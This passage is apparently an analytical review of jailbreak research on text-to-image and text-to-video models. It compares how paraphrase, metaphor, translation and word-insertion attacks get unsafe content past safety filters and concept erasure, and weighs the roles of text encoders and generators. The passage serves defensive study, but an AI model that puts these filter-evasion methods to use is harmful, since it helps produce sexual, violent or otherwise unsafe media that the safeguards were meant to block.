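Instead of using odd strings, an attacker can describe the intended scene in fluent language that never names it. This paraphrase attack works only if the text encoder captures what the description implies. Otherwise, the model generates a literal scene. Developers choose stronger encoders so that ordinary users get the scene they have in mind, and the same improvement should help an attacker who writes well. Encoders that weaken token-level attacks might therefore make video models more vulnerable to paraphrases.

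### A kite that the prompt never names

Suppose a developer blocks the word "kite" and a user types "a red diamond of cloth tugging at its string above the sand". A model with weak language understanding might draw a red gemstone on a piece of cloth, while one with better understanding might combine the shape, the string and the pull, and draw a kite.

Even then, the kite would not prove that the model had inferred anything. Captions of kite photographs probably often mention strings and sand, so the encoder could link those words to "kite" by association alone. If the same words in a jumbled order also produced a kite, association would be the more likely explanation.

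Better language understanding can also work against the attacker. An attacker might describe a kite as "a paper bird on a string", but the phrase could equally mean a folded paper bird hanging from a thread, and a model that follows the text closely may well draw the folded bird. The argument that better understanding makes paraphrase attacks easier is most convincing for descriptions that fit only one object.

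The generator also affects the result. Let r be the share of direct requests for a kite that produce one, and k the share of riddles from which a model infers the kite. If inferring the kite and drawing it are independent, riddles succeed at a rate of k·r. Model A infers the kite from 30 percent of riddles and draws it for 90 percent of direct requests, so its riddles succeed 27 percent of the time. Model B infers the kite from 80 percent of riddles but draws it for only 30 percent of direct requests, because its training data contained few kites, so its riddles succeed 24 percent of the time. A has the higher success rate even though B infers the kite from far more riddles. Dividing each model's riddle success rate by its direct-request rate recovers k, which is 0.3 for A and 0.8 for B.

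Filters distort this ratio. If a filter lets through a fraction a of the riddles and a fraction b of the direct requests, the ratio becomes k·a/b. A filter that blocks half the direct requests and none of the riddles would double model B's ratio to 1.6. Since k cannot exceed 1, a ratio above 1 means something other than understanding is helping the riddles succeed.

### Metaphors written for Stable Diffusion 1.4

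In *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether indirect descriptions could get sensitive images past the safety measures of image models. As a harmless example, they describe an airplane as "a flying steel giant that carries many people". They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text poorly. Their attack prompts had a perplexity of about 50, while those from Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion exceeded 10,000, so the metaphors were far closer to normal writing.

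The team made prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has only a CLIP encoder, and ran them unchanged on Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, which also have T5. All three models had the same text and image filters. Each cell gives two success rates, the first from one automatic judge and the second from a multimodal language model.

| Category | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3 | Flux |
|---|---|---|---|
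| Sexual | 68% / 75% | 47% / 50% | 51% / 43% |
| Violent | 91% / 93% | 90% / 92% | 93% / 89% |
| Disturbing | 84% / 82% | 80% / 81% | 78% / 76% |
| Illegal | 69% / 72% | 58% / 68% | 52% / 70% |
| Average | 78.0% / 80.5% | 68.8% / 72.8% | 68.5% / 69.5% |

Zhang and colleagues' statement that the rates stayed above 50 percent after transfer is true of the averages but not of every category. In the sexual category, one judge's rate for Stable Diffusion 3 was 47 percent, and the other judge's rate for Flux was 43 percent.

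Attack success fell by 8 to 11 points on average on the two models with T5, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. If better language understanding helps these attacks, the simplest expectation is that success would rise. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in how well models infer the meaning behind a metaphor. That could be the whole explanation only if Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux understood metaphors less well than the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4, which seems unlikely. It also doesn't explain why success barely fell for the violent prompts.

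The success rate was likely to fall even if both models understood the prompts equally well, because the attackers had selected prompts that worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zhang and colleagues found that the same metaphorical prompt could produce nudity from some starting noise samples but not from others. If a prompt works half the time and the attacker keeps it after one success, its recorded success rate on the source model is 100 percent, but repeated runs on that model would succeed only about half the time. Rerunning the chosen prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with fresh noise would show how much of the fall comes from this selection.

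The filters may account for more of the difference. In the sexual category, 99 percent of prompts got past both filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only about 80 percent did on the newer models. The text filter received the same words each time, so the image filter must have blocked more of the newer models' pictures, possibly because they showed the content more clearly.

The success rates never exceed the share of prompts that got past the filters, which suggests that blocked images count as failures. A model that understood a metaphor better could therefore score lower, because more of its images might be blocked. If all the additional blocked images showed the content, the first judge's rate would rise from 47 to about 66 percent on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 51 to about 69 percent on Flux, close to the original 68 percent. The language-model judge's rate would still drop from the original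 75 percent, to about 69 percent on Stable Diffusion 3 and 61 percent on Flux. Filtering Stable Diffusion 3's training images could also have lowered its rate.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues had four language models rate how likely 100 of the metaphorical prompts were to have a sexual meaning. Most ratings fell in the middle of the scale, while explicit prompts scored near 1 and safe ones near 0. These models process language much better than any encoder in the transfer experiment, yet their ratings still showed the prompts to be ambiguous. Even a perfect encoder would therefore not always lead to the scene the attacker wants, because many of the descriptions allow an innocent reading, like the paper bird on a string.

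### Prompts written by a language model on Flux

Jiang and colleagues also tested Flux with Reason2Attack, in which a language model writes the prompts. On unmodified Flux, these prompts succeeded 67.9 percent of the time for nudity, compared with 44.0 percent for the original prompts. For violence, the rates were 71.9 and 65.5 percent.

The increase for nudity, from 48 to 74 of 109 prompts, is too large to attribute to chance. The increase for violence, from 154 to 169 of 235, could be chance, and Ring-A-Bell's prompts did slightly better there. The original prompts came from ordinary users, who may not have asked for nudity outright, so the language model may just have made the requests clearer and left Flux less to infer. Testing plain requests for the same scenes would show whether this was the case.

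Jiang and colleagues tested seven versions of Flux that had been edited with concept erasure to remove nudity or violence. On these versions, the original nudity prompts succeeded 10 to 44 percent of the time, and the language model's prompts succeeded 40 to 73 percent of the time, with a gain of at least 25 percentage points on every version. For violence, the change ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 9. At least for nudity, concept erasure weakened the response to the original prompts, but other descriptions still worked.

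For nudity, the language model's prompts also beat Ring-A-Bell's on all seven versions, by at least 28 points. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the reverse on Stable Diffusion, where Ring-A-Bell beat the metaphors against five of six built-in defences. One would expect this reversal if T5 favours fluent text and CLIP favours strings found with CLIP.

This reversal is weak evidence about the encoder. The two studies used different fluent attacks and different prompts, and on Stable Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell had the advantage of searching with the model's own encoder. For violence, Ring-A-Bell still beat the fluent prompts on four of the seven edited versions of Flux. Running both sets of fluent prompts on both models would show whether the reversal depends on the model or on the attack.

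### Models that miss what a prompt implies

The idea that poor language understanding can protect a video model dates to at least 2024, when *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested four early video systems on 4,400 prompts in 12 categories of unsafe content. Open-Sora 1.1 was the only system without a safety filter. GPT-4 judged 49.2 percent of its videos unsafe when the prompts asked for explicit sexual content, but 19.7 percent when the content was implied. Miao and colleagues concluded that the model had not understood the implication.

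They described this as a trade-off between usability and safety. A model that cannot represent a complex idea cannot represent a harmful version of it, so they expected risks to grow as video models improved. One of their categories covered videos in which each frame is harmless but the sequence is not. Pika produced unsafe videos for 81.3 percent of these prompts, while the other three systems did so for at most 10.1 percent. The team attributed the difference to Pika's better rendering of continuous movement and change. This rendering ability belongs to the generator, so the trade-off does not depend only on language understanding.

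Open-Sora 1.1 already used T5, so having a language encoder was not enough to convey implied content reliably, but a later study suggests that this limit was not fixed. *T2V-OptJail* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested fluent prompts for getting past video models' filters on the same version of Open-Sora. The prompts succeeded 50 percent of the time for implied sexual content. For three kinds of harm that emerge over time, they succeeded between 64 and 82 percent of the time, compared with 3.7 percent in the earlier benchmark. Because the model and its encoder had not changed, the wording of the prompts or the way the studies scored the videos must have made much of the difference.

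*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares image diffusion models with image generators built on multimodal language models. The language-model generators produced more unsafe images, which the paper attributes to their stronger understanding of complex prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a diffusion model, produced damaged images for 80.0 percent of unsafe prompts, while Bagel, which had the highest rate among the language-model generators, did so for 4.5 percent.

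Damaged images make the diffusion models look safer if those images are counted as safe. A model that spoils 80 percent of its images can then score at most 20 percent unsafe, even if every intact image shows the requested content. The study attributes the damage to poor language understanding, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has T5 as well as two CLIP encoders, and gaps in its training images could also cause the damage. The study also compares whole models, which differ in much more than how they process text.

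Ma and colleagues left complex attack prompts out of SafeGen-Bench because they thought current image-to-video models followed instructions too poorly. Since the benchmark didn't test these prompts, it doesn't show that they would have failed.

The benchmark's main results for the three open models fit a trade-off between quality and safety. I2VGen-XL had the lowest average quality score, at 50.1, followed by Open-Sora-Plan at 63.2 and CogVideoX at 66.8. Average unsafety scores rose in the same order, at 31.0, 33.6 and 44.5. This link is partly due to the benchmark's design, since quality mainly measures how well a video follows the prompt, and the prompts describe harmful events. The order did not hold for sexual content, where CogVideoX scored highest of the three on quality and lowest on unsafety.

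Ma and colleagues also describe a higher level of ability, at which a model follows a prompt, recognises possible harm and adjusts the video to avoid it. At that level, better understanding would protect against paraphrases, but Ma and colleagues place most current models below it. An encoder could not provide this protection alone, because the generator or another part of the system would have to be trained to act on what the encoder represents.

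### Translation as an extreme paraphrase

Translation changes all of a prompt's words without relying on metaphor. The Chinese self-harm prompts that Ma and colleagues tested stayed effective on Open-Sora-Plan, whose mT5 encoder was trained on Chinese, but were much less effective on CogVideoX and I2VGen-XL.

The text filter in the experiment blocked 35 percent of the original self-harm prompts but only 9 percent of the translations. Translation therefore helped an attacker most on Open-Sora-Plan, where the translated prompts kept their effect and were more likely than the originals to pass the filter. Broader language understanding made the attack easier in this case because the encoder covered a language that the filter handled poorly.

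An encoder's support for a language is not enough to ensure that translated prompts work well. Open-Sora-Plan's quality score on misinformation prompts fell from 51.3 to 28.8 after translation into Chinese, even though its encoder, mT5, supports Chinese. mT5 may have represented these prompts less accurately, or the generator may have been trained on too few Chinese captions to use the embeddings well. Wan's encoder is also multilingual, and its generator was trained on Chinese captions, so Chinese prompts should keep more of their meaning. A filter for Wan would need to work at least as well in Chinese as in English.

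### Fluent attacks on video models with known encoders

In *VEIL*, Ying, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested innocent-looking descriptions that lead video models to produce unsafe scenes. They compared their attack with direct requests and with DACA, an earlier fluent attack developed for image models. The table gives success rates as judged by GPT-4, along with Open-Sora 1.1 results from Liu and colleagues, who used their own attack. The last column divides DACA's rate by the rate for direct requests.

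| Model | Main encoder | Direct requests | Study's own attack | DACA | DACA ÷ direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1, 1.3B | umT5 | 42% | 45% | 30% | 0.71 |
| CogVideoX-5B | T5 | 47% | 50% | 35% | 0.74 |
| HunyuanVideo | multimodal language model | 49% | 55% | 36% | 0.73 |
| Open-Sora 1.1, with added filters | T5 | 55.7% | 67.1% | 22.3% | 0.40 |

In the top three rows, Ying and colleagues' attack worked best on HunyuanVideo, which has a multimodal language-model encoder, but so did direct requests. Compared with direct requests, the attack added 6 points on HunyuanVideo and 3 each on Wan and CogVideoX. With 700 prompts per model, chance alone could produce gaps of about five points between two independent runs, so the larger gain on HunyuanVideo is not good evidence that better language understanding helped the attack.

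DACA kept between 71 and 74 percent of the direct success rate on all three models. If that share measured how often a model inferred the intended scene, the three encoders would be about equally good at it. Ring-A-Bell's rates were lower and varied much more, at 8, 27 and 24 percent. These results are consistent with fluent prompts transferring between encoders better than token-level ones, but they don't show that any of these encoders makes fluent attacks easier.

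The average share combines very different results across categories. DACA's rewording cut the success rate for explicit sexual content from 98 percent or more to between 28 and 36 percent. For disturbing content, public figures, political topics and copyright, it succeeded more often than direct requests on all three models. Inference alone can't explain those increases. A reworded prompt may instead describe the scene more concretely, which leaves the model less to infer.

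It is also unclear which model the HunyuanVideo row describes. Ying and colleagues give its full name as Hunyuan-1.8B-Instruct, which is the name of a Tencent language model. Both releases of HunyuanVideo use a multimodal language model as the main encoder, but only the original also has a CLIP summary. The models in the table also differ greatly in size, and the Wan model was the smallest in its family.

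DACA kept only 40 percent of the direct success rate on Open-Sora 1.1, a lower share than on CogVideoX, though both models use T5. This may be because Open-Sora is older or because Liu and colleagues had added text and image filters to it. These two models differed far more from each other than the three models with different encoders did.

Liu and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder to score how well each candidate prompt kept the original meaning, whichever video model they were attacking. Their search therefore favoured wordings that CLIP placed close to the original prompt, even though Open-Sora relies on T5. Scoring candidates with T5 might have led to different prompts and a higher or lower success rate. The result shows that prompts chosen partly with CLIP can work on a T5 model, but the search also used feedback from Open-Sora's videos, so this was not a clean transfer test.

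*Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested fluent prompts against the filters of commercial video models and reports success rates from 68.6 percent on Sora 2 to 84.1 percent on Hailuo. The success rate on Kling 1.0 was 78.6 percent, about twice the 37.9 percent that Liu and colleagues reported for the same version. The attack and test conditions can therefore affect the success rate more than the choice of model does.

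One such condition is the number of attempts, which Lee and colleagues capped at 15 per request. If each attempt independently had a 10 percent chance of success, at least one of the 15 would succeed 79 percent of the time. That success rate would be weak evidence of how well a model understands any one prompt.

### What else could explain the differences

Filters probably account for much of the advantage of fluent prompts over direct requests. Ying and colleagues found that their attack beat direct requests by 18 to 27 points on four commercial models. All four appeared to filter their output, and two also filtered prompts. On the three open models, for which they list no filters, the advantage was only 3 to 6 points. If the attack mainly benefited from the models' understanding of language, its advantage should have been large on the open models too. Liu and colleagues similarly suspect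 that stricter filters explain their attack's lower success rates on Luma and Kling.

Training data can prevent a model from producing some content, however the prompt is worded. In the 2024 benchmark, Gen-2 showed no blood in response to gory prompts, and Miao and colleagues suspected that its developer had trained it to avoid blood. If so, even a paraphrase that Gen-2 understood perfectly would have failed. Poor video quality can also make an attack fail, because the judge records a failure when a model understands the request but cannot draw it recognisably.

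Automatic judges add further uncertainty, especially when unsafe content is only implied. In the disturbing content category, GPT-4 rated 73.4 percent of Pika's videos unsafe, while human reviewers rated 97.8 percent unsafe. Across the four systems, the correlation between GPT-4 and human reviewers was 0.60 in this category, compared with more than 0.8 in most others. Miao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 misses scenes that frighten people without showing anything explicit. An automatic judge could therefore miss some successful paraphrase attacks.

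None of the three attack studies names the encoders of the commercial systems it tested, so the commercial results cannot be grouped by encoder. Lee and colleagues' attack succeeded 77.2 percent of the time on Luma Ray2 and 78.2 percent on Veo 2, but we cannot tell from these rates whether the two models share an encoder.

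## The view that the generator, more than the encoder, decides the outcome

Success rates for complete systems don't measure how much of a result comes from the text encoder. A more direct test is to attack the same video model twice, once with a search that uses only its encoder and once with a search that scores the finished videos. If the encoder decides the outcome, the first search should do nearly as well as the second. T2VAttack (December 2025, later revised) made this comparison on four open models: ModelScope, CogVideoX, Open-Sora 1.2 and HunyuanVideo. The video search did much more damage than the encoder search, which did little.

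On this view, a prompt can shift an embedding in many ways, and the generator determines which of those shifts change the video. A prompt that ruins one model's videos might therefore have no effect on another model with the same encoder.

### Two scores for damage

T2VAttack's semantic score measures how well a video matches the original prompt. T2VAttack computes their similarity with a network trained to match videos with text, then rescales it so that 0.364, the top of a reference range, becomes 100. ModelScope's average score of 81.1 before any attack is therefore a similarity of about 0.295, and a loss of 25 points is a drop of about 0.09.

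The motion score uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. The flow is capped at 10 and rescaled to run from 0 to 100. A frozen video, the goal of an attack on motion, scores 0.

Motion scores are hard to compare between models because they depend on the number of frames. HunyuanVideo scored 35.1 with 17 frames and 72.2 with 49. In the main experiment, ModelScope and CogVideoX made 16 frames per clip, while the other two models made 49. The semantic score is steadier, and changing HunyuanVideo's resolution, frame count or number of denoising steps moved it by less than three points.

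The prompts, 105 for the semantic score and 52 for motion, describe harmless scenes such as a panda cooking or a train speeding along its tracks. The team took them from an existing benchmark and from GPT-4o, and kept only those that all four models handled well. This leaves plenty of room for scores to fall, but it may also make the prompts harder to disrupt than ordinary ones.

### The same models attacked in two ways

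For the encoder search, the team adapted the query-free attack by Zhuang and colleagues, which adds five characters to a prompt to push its embedding away from the original. They ran the attack separately against each model's encoder, using three search methods.

The team's own attacks run the video model many times and keep the edits whose videos score lowest. One attack replaces up to three words with synonyms. Another inserts a single ordinary word, and a variant also changes some of the inserted word's characters. The table shows how many points each attack took off the semantic score. For the query-free attack, the table lists the largest drop among the three search methods.

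| Model | Encoder attacked | Score before | Query-free | Synonyms | Inserted word | Inserted word, altered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | CLIP | 81.1 | 3.3 | 24.4 | 25.1 | 19.8 |
| CogVideoX | T5 | 79.8 | 2.8 | 27.1 | 24.7 | 17.5 |
| Open-Sora 1.2 | T5 | 80.1 | 2.4 | 25.6 | 30.1 | 19.7 |
| HunyuanVideo | Llama | 83.0 | 0.8 | 24.2 | 21.4 | 15.9 |

The encoder column applies only to the query-free attack, because the other attacks don't use the encoder separately from the rest of the model. HunyuanVideo also has a CLIP summary of the prompt, which the query-free search did not use.

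Synonyms lowered the four models' scores by 29 to 34 percent, although the models use three very different kinds of encoder. If the encoder largely determined how fragile a model is, the drops would probably vary more. The similarity could also come from the choice of prompts, because the team had already removed those that any of the four models handled badly.

The query-free attack had worked far better on images. Its best search method lowered the CLIP score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by 27 percent, while the best method on ModelScope lowered the score by 4 percent. Five random characters lowered Stable Diffusion's score by about 2 percent, so the optimized characters affected ModelScope only slightly more than random ones affected Stable Diffusion.

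The generator may explain this gap, since ModelScope and Stable Diffusion 1.4 both have CLIP encoders. But the encoders are different CLIP models, and the two studies also used different prompts and different networks to score the results. Running the attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has the same type of OpenCLIP encoder as ModelScope, would help separate these causes. Success there would make the prompts or the video generator a more likely cause than the encoder, and failure would suggest the reverse.

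The results for motion are even less favourable to the encoder search.

| Model | Motion score before | Change, query-free | Change, synonyms | Change, inserted word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 45.2 | 0.0 to −5.4 | −35.9 | −41.8 |
| CogVideoX | 83.6 | −5.1 to −6.7 | −54.3 | −62.9 |
| Open-Sora 1.2 | 67.9 | +1.4 to +4.3 | −48.5 | −62.4 |
| HunyuanVideo | 72.1 | +1.4 to +4.2 | −35.5 | −29.9 |

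On Open-Sora and HunyuanVideo, the five characters made the videos move slightly more. CogVideoX and Open-Sora both use T5, yet every search method reduced motion on CogVideoX and increased it on Open-Sora. The searches did not produce identical prompts for the two models, and changes of a few points over 52 prompts may be chance. Still, an attacker with only T5 probably could not have predicted whether motion would increase or decrease.

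A motion score can fall because the moving object has vanished, which would be a semantic failure rather than a loss of motion. To check for this on ModelScope, the team added a term to the search objective that rewards similarity to a frozen version of the original video. Motion still fell from 45.2 to 6.8, compared with 3.4 without the term. The term raised similarity to the original video from 67.0 to 86.2 out of 100. So a prompt can remove most of the movement while keeping much of the scene. On CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo, however, some prompts lowered the score by shrinking the moving object or calming the background, while the object kept moving.

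### Equal distances with unequal effects

On ModelScope, the team measured how far the encoder search moved the embeddings, to check whether a failure to move them explained its weak results. They defined the distance as one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered prompts.

| Attack on ModelScope | Average displacement | Semantic points lost | Rank correlation between the two |
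|---|---|---|---|
| Query-free, greedy search | 0.23 | 3.3 | 0.08 |
| Query-free, genetic algorithm | 0.26 | 2.6 | 0.01 |
| Query-free, gradient search | 0.14 | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| Inserted word, chosen by its video | 0.21 | 25.1 | – |

The embeddings moved about as far in the attacks that failed as in the one that worked. The last column is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the prompts rank in the same order by displacement as by damage, and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Within each version of the query-free attack, damage was hardly greater for prompts whose embeddings moved further.

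For a small step in the embedding, the change in a generator's output is roughly

ΔF ≈ J · Δe,

where Δe is the step and J is a table of sensitivities, one for each combination of an output and an input number. The encoder and the two prompts fix Δe, but J belongs to the generator. Two steps of the same length can therefore have very different effects.

Suppose an encoder maps "a red kite over a beach" to (4, 0, 0), one altered prompt to (4, 3, 0), and another to (4, 0, 3). Each altered prompt is 3 units from the original and has a cosine similarity of 4/5 with it, so its displacement is 0.2. Generators A and B both use this encoder. For an embedding (a, b, c), the semantic score is 20a − b − 8c on A and 20a − 8b − c on B.

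| Prompt | Embedding | Displacement | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 0, 0) | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| First altered prompt | (4, 3, 0) | 0.2 | 77 | 56 |
| Second altered prompt | (4, 0, 3) | 0.2 | 56 | 77 |

An attacker who measures only displacement cannot tell the two altered prompts apart. On A, the first lowers the score by 3 points and the second by 24, close to the drops that the query-free attack and the inserted word caused on ModelScope. On B, the first does more damage than the second, so the prompt that damages A most would transfer badly to B even though A and B share an encoder.

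The example also suggests how a correlation between displacement and score can vanish. If a search always moves embeddings along the second coordinate, by anything from 1 to 3 units, the losses on A range from 1 to 3 points. Displacement affects the score in this case, but ordinary variation of a few points between videos would hide the effect.

If the correlations cover all 105 semantic prompts, as their published significance levels imply, a measured value of 0.08 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.3. A strong link within each attack is therefore unlikely, but a weak one remains possible. The correlations come only from ModelScope, so we don't know whether displacement in T5 or Llama predicts damage any better.

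Work on image models supports the idea that direction matters more than distance. In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the embedding that a generator responds to. They generated many images from one prompt and, for pairs of these images, computed how the embedding of a chosen word, such as "cat", would have to change to move the generator's prediction from one image toward the other. They then extracted the main directions from 10,000 such calculations.

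The team tested these directions by moving the word's embedding a step along them, regenerating the image and measuring how much it changed. On a version of SDXL, steps along the discovered directions changed the images by 0.223 to 0.288, depending on the word, while random steps of the same length changed them by 0.068 to 0.095. The generator was therefore about three times as sensitive to some directions as to a typical one. The experiment bypassed the text encoder by changing the embeddings directly, so the difference can't come from how the encoder handles words.

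Skierś and colleagues also trained a small model on pictures of simple shapes, where they knew which directions mattered. Its conditioning vector had 64 numbers, but for triangles only four directions changed the picture. In such a model, a random step has on average 4/64 of its squared length in those four directions, or about a quarter of its length. Text searches don't take random steps, because words can reach only some embeddings. But there is no particular reason to expect a search that maximizes displacement to favour the directions a generator uses.

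The query-free attack may also fail partly because it adds its characters at the end of the prompt. CLIP passes information only forward, so the vectors at the original words don't change, and ModelScope's generator can still use the ones for "kite" and "beach". Only the vectors at the added characters and after them can change, including the one at the end marker, from which CLIP takes its summary. Position cannot explain most of the failure, though. ModelScope still lost 20.0 points when a whole word, chosen by its effect on the video, was inserted at the end, compared with 25.1 for a word at the beginning.

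### How much comes from trying more words

T2VAttack's comparison has a weakness that favours the generator view. The query-free attack submits one finished prompt to the video model, while the insertion attack tries 64 words and reports the one with the lowest score. On ModelScope, the loss depended heavily on how many words the attack tried.

| Words tried per prompt | Semantic points lost |
|---|---|
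| 8 | 11.9 |
| 16 | 16.7 |
| 32 | 20.3 |
| 64 | 25.1 |

Each doubling added about four points. Eight words is three doublings from one, so if the trend continued, a single random word would cause almost no drop. This extrapolation is crude, but another of the team's results is consistent with it. Replacing the first word of the prompt with a random word caused a drop of 4.0 points, whereas inserting a word in front of it caused a drop of 25.1. About nine in ten of the prompts start with "a" or "an", so the two edits produce nearly the same text, and a missing article can hardly explain a 21-point difference. The most likely explanation is that the insertion figure is the worst of 64 attempts, while the substitution figure comes from only one.

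If so, a typical inserted word does about as much damage as the query-free attack, and the insertion attack succeeds by finding the rare word that does far more. This is still evidence that an attacker gains a lot by watching the videos, but it is weaker evidence that the encoder is a poor guide, because the encoder search had no step for discarding prompts that failed. The team could generate 64 query-free prompts for each scene, make a video from each and keep the most damaged one. If the loss stayed near 3 points, displacement would be useless as a guide, but if it rose to 20, most of the published gap would come from the number of attempts.

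The video search also chooses its edits using the same score that later measures their success. Some of the 25 points may therefore come from videos that the scoring network rates as much worse than a person would. The published examples include videos in which the main subject has disappeared, so at least part of the damage is real. Generating new videos from the chosen edits with fresh starting noise, then scoring them with a second network, would show how much of the damage is real.

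### Synonyms, inserted words and altered characters

The edits affect the prompt's meaning differently, which affects what can be inferred about encoders from the losses. A synonym should preserve the meaning, but the attack takes its candidates from a dictionary database that may list several senses of a word. In one example, it replaced a verb for fighting with one for packing things into boxes. A video that follows the new verb counts as a failure under the semantic score, although the encoder and generator may have handled the text correctly. The similarity in meaning between the original and edited prompts, measured with a separate sentence encoder, was 0.81 to 0.84 for synonyms and 0.89 to 0.90 for inserted words.

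Inserted words raise a similar doubt. Those that lowered the semantic score most were disproportionately nouns, while nouns and verbs did the most damage to motion. If someone types "lighthouse" in front of "a red kite over a beach" and the model draws a lighthouse but no kite, it has followed part of the request. It may have given the first noun too much weight, and either the encoder or the generator could be responsible.

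Removing the word that mattered most to the video lowered ModelScope's score by 21.8 points. The best inserted word did slightly more damage, even though every original word was still there. Swapping the most important word with another lowered the score by only 7.9 points.

Changing characters in the inserted word weakened the attack on all four models, even though the team tried additional spellings and kept the most damaging one. The loss from the attack shrank by 21 percent on ModelScope, 29 percent on CogVideoX, 35 percent on Open-Sora and 26 percent on HunyuanVideo. If any disturbance of the embedding were enough, a garbled word should have worked about as well as an intact one, so much of the damage seems to depend on the encoder recognising the word. The reduction was largest on the two T5 models, which fits the view that T5 gives odd strings less meaning than CLIP does, though four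 models are too few to establish this.

It mattered less which encoder's vocabulary the words came from. The attack lowered ModelScope's score by 23.1 points with words from the vocabulary of CLIP, its own encoder, and by 22.2 with words from T5's, so an attacker gained little by matching the encoder. However, the team had first removed fragments and misspellings from the lists, and CLIP can process ordinary words from either list.

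HunyuanVideo lost about as much as ModelScope to synonyms (24.2 points against 24.4) but less to an inserted word (21.4 against 25.1). The team attributes the smaller loss to HunyuanVideo's prompt rewriter. This is plausible, because a language model that rephrases the prompt could drop a noun that doesn't belong but would be unlikely to undo a synonym.

It is unclear whether a rewriter was running. The team says it ran HunyuanVideo with Diffusers, a public software library. The library's documentation for HunyuanVideo lists a Llama encoder, a CLIP encoder and a fixed instruction placed before the prompt, but no rewriter. The team may have added one separately. If it did, the 0.8-point loss from the query-free attack would be weak evidence about Llama's effect, because the five characters might never have reached Llama.

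The rewriter alone also can't account for the motion results. HunyuanVideo lost 41 percent of its motion score to inserted words, while the other models lost 75 percent or more. But it was also the most resistant to synonyms, losing 49 percent compared with 65 to 79 percent for the others. HunyuanVideo's generator has 13 billion parameters, far more than the others', and a stronger generator may preserve motion under many kinds of prompt. The instruction before the prompt may also explain the results, since it directs the language model's attention to actions and movement. With only 105 prompts, the 3.7-point gap between HunyuanVideo and ModelScope on inserted words may also be partly due to chance.

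### How defenders of the shared-encoder view can respond

The query-free attack pushes an embedding away from its starting point. The factorization argument sets no minimum on the damage this does, so it is compatible with large displacements that do little damage. If two prompts with nearly identical embeddings produced clearly different videos from the same noise, that would count against the argument, but T2VAttack did not look for such pairs.

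An encoder search can also be restricted to a particular direction in the embedding. The object-removing version of the query-free attack by Zhuang and colleagues counts a position in the embedding only if it changed in the same direction in all ten pairs of sentences with and without the object. This attack would be worth running on the four video models because it needs only the encoder and doesn't treat all displacement as equal.

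Aiming the prompt matters even more when the attacker wants specific content. T2VAttack measured how badly videos fit their prompts, not whether a prompt could restore an erased concept or produce harmful content. To restore a concept, an attacker needs to bring the prompt close to a known region of the embedding space, and can use the encoder to measure how close it is. Ring-A-Bell searched for prompts using only CLIP, and these raised the success rate on every version of Stable Diffusion it tested, though by very different amounts.

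Defenders can also point out that generators with the same encoder may learn to use it in similar ways. Generators A and B in the example respond to different coordinates, but real generators learn from similar captions and pictures, so their sensitivities may overlap. In one such case, Skierś and colleagues applied directions discovered with SDXL to SDXL-DMD, a faster model trained to imitate it, whose images of any one subject tend to look alike. For cars, the FID score between SDXL-DMD's images and SDXL's fell from 37.6 to 25.5, slightly better than the 26.4 from SDXL-DMD's own directions. SDXL's directions did at least as well as SDXL-DMD's own for all five subjects. However, SDXL-DMD inherits much of its behaviour from SDXL, so this shows transfer between related generators but not whether it happens between unrelated ones.

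T2VAttack's prompts could help settle whether the generator or the encoder matters more. The paper measured each damaging word's effect on the model used to find it, so its results show how vulnerable each model is but not whether the attacks transfer. CogVideoX and Open-Sora have the same type of T5 encoder but generators from different developers. A researcher could take the words that did the most damage on CogVideoX and insert them into the same prompts on Open-Sora and ModelScope, with random words for comparison. If the generator determines which words do damage, the CogVideoX words should do no more damage than random ones on Open-Sora. If the encoder determines it, they should do clearly more damage than random words on Open-Sora, and the difference should shrink on ModelScope, which uses CLIP. Researchers could repeat the test with Wan and LongCat-Video, which both use umT5, an encoder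 that none of T2VAttack's four models uses.

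## Which component carries the attack when a system has several encoders and a prompt rewriter

T2VAttack's encoder search on HunyuanVideo targeted Llama and not the model's CLIP summary, so the search's failure is weak evidence about CLIP. The same difficulty arises with any model that has more than one text encoder. Among image models, Stable Diffusion 3 has three and HiDream-I1 has four (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026, *Tuning Just Enough*). A rewriter may also change the prompt before any encoder receives it. When an attack works on such a system, the attacker's meaning may have passed through every encoder or only one.

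### What an attacker can change through each route

A pooled CLIP vector affects every patch of the picture in the same way, so an attacker who controls only this vector can't choose where an object appears but may still change what the model draws. *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers* (Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) changed the style of a car in a picture by exaggerating the difference between the pooled vectors for "modern car" and "old car". Someone who can only type a prompt can't exaggerate the difference this way, so the usual effect is smaller.

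T5 produces a vector for each token, and each patch can attend to different tokens, so an attack can try to change one object and leave the others alone. The change won't be perfectly contained, because T5 mixes information in both directions, so editing one word slightly alters the vectors of the others.

With a causal language model, adding text after "a red kite over a beach" doesn't change the original words' states, but adding text before it changes all of them. HunyuanVideo's token refiner then mixes the states in both directions, so text added at the end can still affect the representation of "kite" that the generator receives.

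Starodubcev and colleagues measured the pooled vector's contribution by setting it to zero in two fast image models, Flux schnell and HiDream-Fast. They used 1,000 short prompts of 10 tokens and 1,000 long ones of 77. For comparison, they removed the main language encoder, which is T5 in Flux and Llama in HiDream. The table gives the CLIP score, which is higher when the image matches the prompt better.

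| Model and prompts | Nothing removed | Without the pooled CLIP vector | Without the main language encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux schnell, short | 30.1 | 29.0 | 28.9 |
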